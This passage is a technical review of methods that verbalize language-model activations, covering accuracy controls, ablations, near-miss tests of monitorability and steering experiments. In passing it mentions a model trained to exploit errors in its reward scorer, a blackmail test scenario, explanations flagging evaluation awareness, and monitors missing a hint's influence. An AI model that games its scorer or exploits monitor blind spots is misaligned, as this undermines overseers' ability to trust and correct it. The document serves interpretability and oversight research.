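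To test whether the second route is feasible, Li and colleagues trained inverters, models that reconstruct a text from its activations, on 8.8 million passages. They then gave an ordinary Llama model the reconstructions and the questions. With activations from every token, the average accuracy was again 64 per cent. With a single activation and a much smaller inverter, T5-Base, it was about 30 per cent, compared with 38 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes had many more chances, because an answer counted if it appeared at any of the layers where the researchers inserted the activation. With one source layer and one target layer, its accuracy dropped to about 10 per cent.

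The two-step questions in the adapter experiment have the same weakness. This is less of a problem for SAE decoder directions because they have no source text to recover.

### Facts that only one model knows

A stricter test gives the model under study knowledge that the describing model lacks. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, including a country of origin, a favourite food and a favourite board game. They fine-tuned the model under study on biographies and interviews of these people, then asked a describing model that had never seen those texts to identify the attributes from the activations. The table shows accuracy for the country of origin, with Llama in both roles.

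| Invented people | Ordinary prompt | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the name's usual associations | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| The same attributes, shuffled between people | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Made-up names and made-up attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 72 per cent accuracy in the first row mostly reflects what the names suggested to the describing model, rather than private knowledge it read from the fine-tuned model. Accuracy fell to 3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the attributes so that they no longer fit the names, and rose when they scored those same answers against the original attributes.

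They also tried the reverse, in which only the describing model had learned the facts. If its descriptions came only from the activation, it should then do no better than guessing. The next table shows results averaged across the six attributes. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so a random guess would be right at least a tenth of the time.

| Method | Both models know the facts | Only the describing model knows them |
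|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 35% | 37% |
| LatentQA | 24% | 27% |

Accuracy did not fall when the model under study had learned nothing about these people. The describing model could answer from the name alone, using what it had learned in its own training.

The activations behind the zeros in the earlier table may have held little of this information in a readable form, since a linear probe trained on activations from the model that knew the facts averaged only 25 per cent. Zero also isn't a fixed limit, as Karvonen's Activation Oracles, with more varied training, later reached about 14 per cent on a similar task. The models that Li and colleagues studied and those they used to write the descriptions all had about eight billion parameters, and none of the methods was a small trained adapter.

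### Removing one part at a time

The natural control for a trained system is to remove one component and repeat the evaluation. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* does this more thoroughly than most work on the subject. It compares five reduced versions with the full system, which has a LoRA on the describing model and an adapter that converts an activation into soft tokens.

| Version | What a high score would mean |
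|---|---|
| Describing model alone, untuned | The question gives the answer away |
| Untuned model with a random adapter | Arbitrary soft tokens are enough to change the answers |
| Adapter trained only to reproduce source texts | Reading the activation needs no training on questions |
| Training on mismatched activations and answers | The system learns typical answers, whatever the activation |
| Tuned model without the adapter | The LoRA has learned to answer from the question |

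The untuned model did poorly by itself, especially on factual questions, and adding random soft tokens didn't help. The adapter trained only on source texts helped modestly. The tuned model without an adapter did much better than the untuned one on classification questions, such as those about tone or intent, but remained far behind the full system on facts and summaries. An answer that names a particular person or place is therefore better evidence that the system has read the activation than one that calls the tone positive.

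The mismatched version carries over easily to a small adapter. Shuffle the descriptions so that each vector has another vector's description, train a second adapter on these pairs, and compare the two adapters' losses on correctly paired held-out data. The second adapter can still learn the style and the most common subjects, but nothing about individual vectors. If $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mis}}$ and $\mathcal{L}$ are the two losses per token and a description has $T$ tokens, then

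$$\frac{T\,(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mis}} - \mathcal{L})}{\ln 2}$$

estimates how many bits about the description the adapter gets from the vector. With losses of 2.6 and 1.8 and eight tokens, this comes to about 9 bits, whereas identifying one of Goodfire's 45,418 features takes 15.5. The 85 per cent of the loss reduction that comes from adding a bias would mostly disappear from this measure, because the second adapter has a bias too.

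Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this gap to choose the constant that multiplies an activation before it enters their verbalizer. They train on correct and on randomised labels at several values of the constant and keep the value with the largest difference in final loss. They call the measure imperfect because a larger constant also changes the loss at the start of training, but it takes little compute and gives fairly stable results across models.

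### What a small number of parameters rules out

Pepper and colleagues defend the scalar affine adapter on the ground that it is too simple to invent anything. For any two vectors,

$$f(h_1) - f(h_2) = \alpha\,(h_1 - h_2).$$

Subtracting one soft token from the other cancels the bias and leaves the difference between the two vectors, multiplied by a constant. The adapter therefore can't apply a different transformation to a particular kind of input.

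This part of the argument is sound, but it doesn't cover the frozen model that reads the soft token and can elaborate on it. A small parameter count therefore gives little protection against descriptions that don't come from the activation. In the test with invented people, Patchscopes had no trained parameters, yet its descriptions included facts that the model under study had never learned.

That error can't happen when a model describes its own activations, because the reader and subject then have the same knowledge. But the model can still identify a name and add information that is stored in its weights but not in the activation. The description of Chuuk Lagoon as the site of history's largest naval battle may be an example.

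The other gap in the defence is the bias, which supplies a default answer. For a weak or unfamiliar activation, the model may give much the same answer, such as the Russian composer, as it gives for a vector of zeros. The defence also doesn't cover the full affine map, which can treat every direction differently.

The mismatched pairs can test the argument. If an adapter's loss on its own shuffled training pairs falls well below what a bias alone can achieve, the adapter has enough capacity to memorise answers. A scalar affine map should be unable to memorise them, but a full matrix trained on SAE directions probably could.

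### True themes and invented details

The most detailed evidence about errors comes from natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe an activation so that a second model can rebuild it from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran one on Claude Opus 4.6 as it processed ordinary text. A smaller Claude model then split each description into separate claims and checked them against the text.

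Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on a historical dynasty, an explanation might correctly identify the subject but name a king who is not in the passage. Quotations are also unreliable. In one test on a poem, the explanations referred to an introductory line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that did not exist. Most false claims were related to the text, which makes them harder to notice. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

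To find signs that separate true claims from false ones, the researchers generated explanations at each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often a claim from the final token also appeared in the earlier explanations. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Recurrence is useful for choosing which claims to check first, but the ten explanations aren't independent. They come from similar activations and the same verbalizer, so a stereotyped guess could recur too.

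They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, and among the false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The pattern was too noisy to use for judging a single claim.

All of this concerns claims about the input, which anyone can check. An explanation may also state that the model suspects it is being tested, which no text can confirm. To test such claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the circumstances and checked whether the explanations changed as expected. They examined explanations at 50 random tokens in each of the model's responses and flagged a response if at least one explanation referred to an evaluation.

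- Among ordinary coding sessions, they flagged 2 of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 sets of test questions, the rate was above 5 per cent. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.
- Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised the rate on all six sets they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- Rewriting the questions to sound more natural lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven sets, though several of the differences were within the noise.

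The explanations evidently track something related to the suspicion of being tested. The percentages have no absolute meaning, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers read. In a scenario that tests whether the model will blackmail someone, the explanations mentioned a test less often than the model's responses did.

### Confident answers and missing concepts

A describing model that answers questions has an extra source of error, since the question suggests what to say. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such models from their verbalizer and asked one about a response on bypassing electronic locks. It gave a confident but unrelated explanation about making a brand name memorable. Simple rewording of a question shifted the scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction. The researchers trust unprompted descriptions more, because a model that mentions Russian before anyone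 has asked about languages can't have taken the idea from a question.

Other researchers in 2026 studied how closely the confidence of Activation Oracles matches their accuracy, and which concepts an oracle stops reporting after tuning. Both matter to anyone who uses a description to decide whether a model is safe. If an oracle is calibrated, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. Small adapters express no confidence, but agreement between samples can stand in for it. At some positions in the two-step test, for example, all ten descriptions named Pablo Neruda. But a strong default can also produce ten identical samples, so testing how well agreement predicts accuracy requires vectors with known answers, preferably of the kind the user wants to read.

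Missing concepts are harder to detect than wrong ones. In one audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. An autoencoder's explanations of a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned this scoring system. A second autoencoder's explanations of a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the resulting habits, but never their common cause. Someone who read only the second set could have concluded that the model had some odd preferences and no overall aim.

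### Telling a true account from a near miss

People who oversee an AI system have to decide between competing accounts of what it is doing, so they need more than a description that is roughly on topic. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests whether explanations from the publicly released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B help with that decision.

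For each conversation, a language model writes a short true account of one aspect, such as what the user asks for. It then writes up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". A judge model reads the autoencoder's explanation and picks the account that fits it best. The score is the share of false versions that the true account beats, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

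A judge can sometimes find the true account without any evidence, perhaps because all the false versions share an odd phrase. Denamganaï therefore repeats the test with an explanation from a different conversation. If this shuffled evidence gives a score of $A_{\mathrm{shuf}}$ and the right evidence gives $A$, the gain is

$$\frac{A - A_{\mathrm{shuf}}}{1 - A_{\mathrm{shuf}}}.$$

A gain of 0 means that the evidence didn't help, and a gain of 1 means that it made the judge perfect.

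| Evidence for the judge (Qwen) | Score | Score with shuffled evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the conversation | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
| Autoencoder's explanation | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |

On Gemma, the explanations gave a gain of about 26 per cent. Among other ways of reading the activation, an Activation Oracle for Gemma gave 19 per cent and the logit lens gave at most 7 per cent on either model. The oracle was at some disadvantage because Denamganaï gave it one general request to describe the text instead of a question about the accounts.

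The explanations were much better at indicating which conversation they came from. When the false accounts accurately described other conversations, the Qwen judge scored 0.857, compared with about 0.5 for shuffled evidence. This fits the finding that the explanations are more reliable about themes than about details.

The near-perfect result for the transcript is partly built in, because the procedure kept only false versions that another judge had rejected after reading the same transcript. But the transcript had to win this contest for a more basic reason. If the conversation settles a fact $Y$, and $T$, $h$ and $Z$ are the transcript, the activation and the explanation, then

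$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;h) \le I(Y;T),$$

where $I$ is the information that one variable provides about another. Each step can lose information about $Y$ but can't add any. An activation can tell an overseer more than the transcript only about matters that also depend on the model's weights, such as a habit from fine-tuning or the reason for an answer.

Denamganaï tests one such case, in which a hint may or may not have changed the model's answer. The model answers a multiple-choice question whose prompt contains a hint, for example that a Stanford professor favours option D. Sometimes the model changes its answer to match the hint, and sometimes the hint points to the answer it would have given anyway. The transcripts look alike, and only a run without the hint can tell them apart.

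Given the activations from one case of each kind, a linear probe would rank them correctly 72 to 73 per cent of the time on Qwen and 76 to 87 per cent on Gemma, depending on the question set. None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint, and judges and other monitors that read them gained 8 per cent at most. The activation contained information that the explanations left out, at least at the one token position tested, just before the model writes its answer. Descriptions at other positions might have mentioned the hint. The probe also had the advantage of being trained on this exact distinction.

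A better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the explanations are accurate, as Denamganaï proves with a relabelling argument. Suppose a verbalizer swapped the words "mouse" and "rabbit" in its explanations, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing the activation. The reconstructions would be exactly as good as before, but the explanations would mislead a human reader.

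To look for private conventions of this kind, Denamganaï ran each autoencoder's reconstructor on the other's explanations. On Qwen's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor distinguished true accounts from false ones as well as Qwen's did. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor had a gain about 12 points higher than Qwen's, so the Gemma pair shares some conventions that Qwen's reconstructor doesn't pick up. Paraphrasing the true accounts reversed that lead. Private conventions aren't the reason the explanations separate true accounts from false ones so poorly, since both autoencoders have that problem.

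### Editing a description and steering with the difference

A description can be accurate even if what it describes doesn't affect what the model does next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by editing an explanation and turning the edit into a change to the activation. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. The test then had four steps.

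1. Replace every reference to the rhyme in the explanation: "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. Pass the original text $z$ and the edited text $z'$ through the reconstructor $R$, and take the difference $\Delta = R(z') - R(z)$.
3. Add the difference to the model's activation at the line break, at a chosen strength $c$:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

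4. Let the model finish the couplet.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, no line ended in "rabbit" any more, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The researchers put the success rate at about half. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Even at the best strength, fewer than 80 per cent of completions ended in one of the two intended words.

A more direct version, which replaced the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text, did not change the rhyme on this model. It worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located the plan. The weaker result on Opus may mean that the plan is spread over several tokens, that it matters more at a different layer, or that the reconstruction is too imprecise.

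The successes may also have a less interesting cause. A vector built from a text full of mice may make the word "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had planned to write "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with a second experiment. The user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones, and the model replies with 42. The researchers took the explanation of the activation at the end of that formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered with the difference between the vectors built from the two versions. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did without steering or with a random vector of the same kind. The edit mentioned no number that the model could copy, so the effect more plausibly came from a changed representation of the reward.

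This second result is fragile. Small changes to the prompt alter how often the model picks even numbers in the first place, and the experiment did not appear to replicate on the public version of the model. Neither test checks an explanation sentence by sentence. The edit to the poem changed every mention of the rabbit at once, so its success isn't evidence for the invented quotations in the same explanation.

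An adapter has no reconstructor, but we can use the method for computing contrastive vectors instead. If a description mentions rabbits, we can compute vectors for "rabbit" and "mouse" from two requests for information, then add their difference to the activation. For an SAE feature, we can add its decoder direction instead. Either addition should have a clearly larger effect than adding a random direction. Adding the same rabbit–mouse difference to activations whose descriptions don't mention rabbits would show how much of the effect comes from making the model more likely to say "rabbit".

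### Controls for a new adapter

The following order puts the cheapest controls first, so that a weak result can end the work early.

1. Ask the describing model the same question with no vector, then with a vector of zeros and with random vectors of the usual length. Treat any subject that appears in these answers as a default.
2. If the vector comes from a text, give the describing model that text in an ordinary prompt. A test on which this baseline matches the adapter can't show that the adapter finds anything beyond the input.
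3. Score each description against another vector's answer, choosing answers of the same kind, such as one author for another. Report the gain over this shuffled score.
4. Train a second adapter on mismatched pairs, and report the difference in held-out loss and in the final score. For a system with a LoRA, also test the tuned model without its activations.
5. Write near misses that change one detail of the true answer, and check whether a judge with only the description can reject them.
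6. Repeat the description at neighbouring tokens and with several random samples. Use vectors with known answers to find out how often a repeated claim is true.
7. Add known concepts to ordinary activations and count how many the descriptions mention. Where a probe finds a property that the descriptions never mention, their silence is no evidence that the property is absent.
8. Fine-tune a copy of the model on facts that contradict the usual associations, and let the original model describe the copy's activations. Count how often the answers match the new facts and how often they match the old ones.
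9. Before claiming that the model uses what a description mentions, change the activation along that direction and measure the effect on the output, with a random direction of equal length for comparison.
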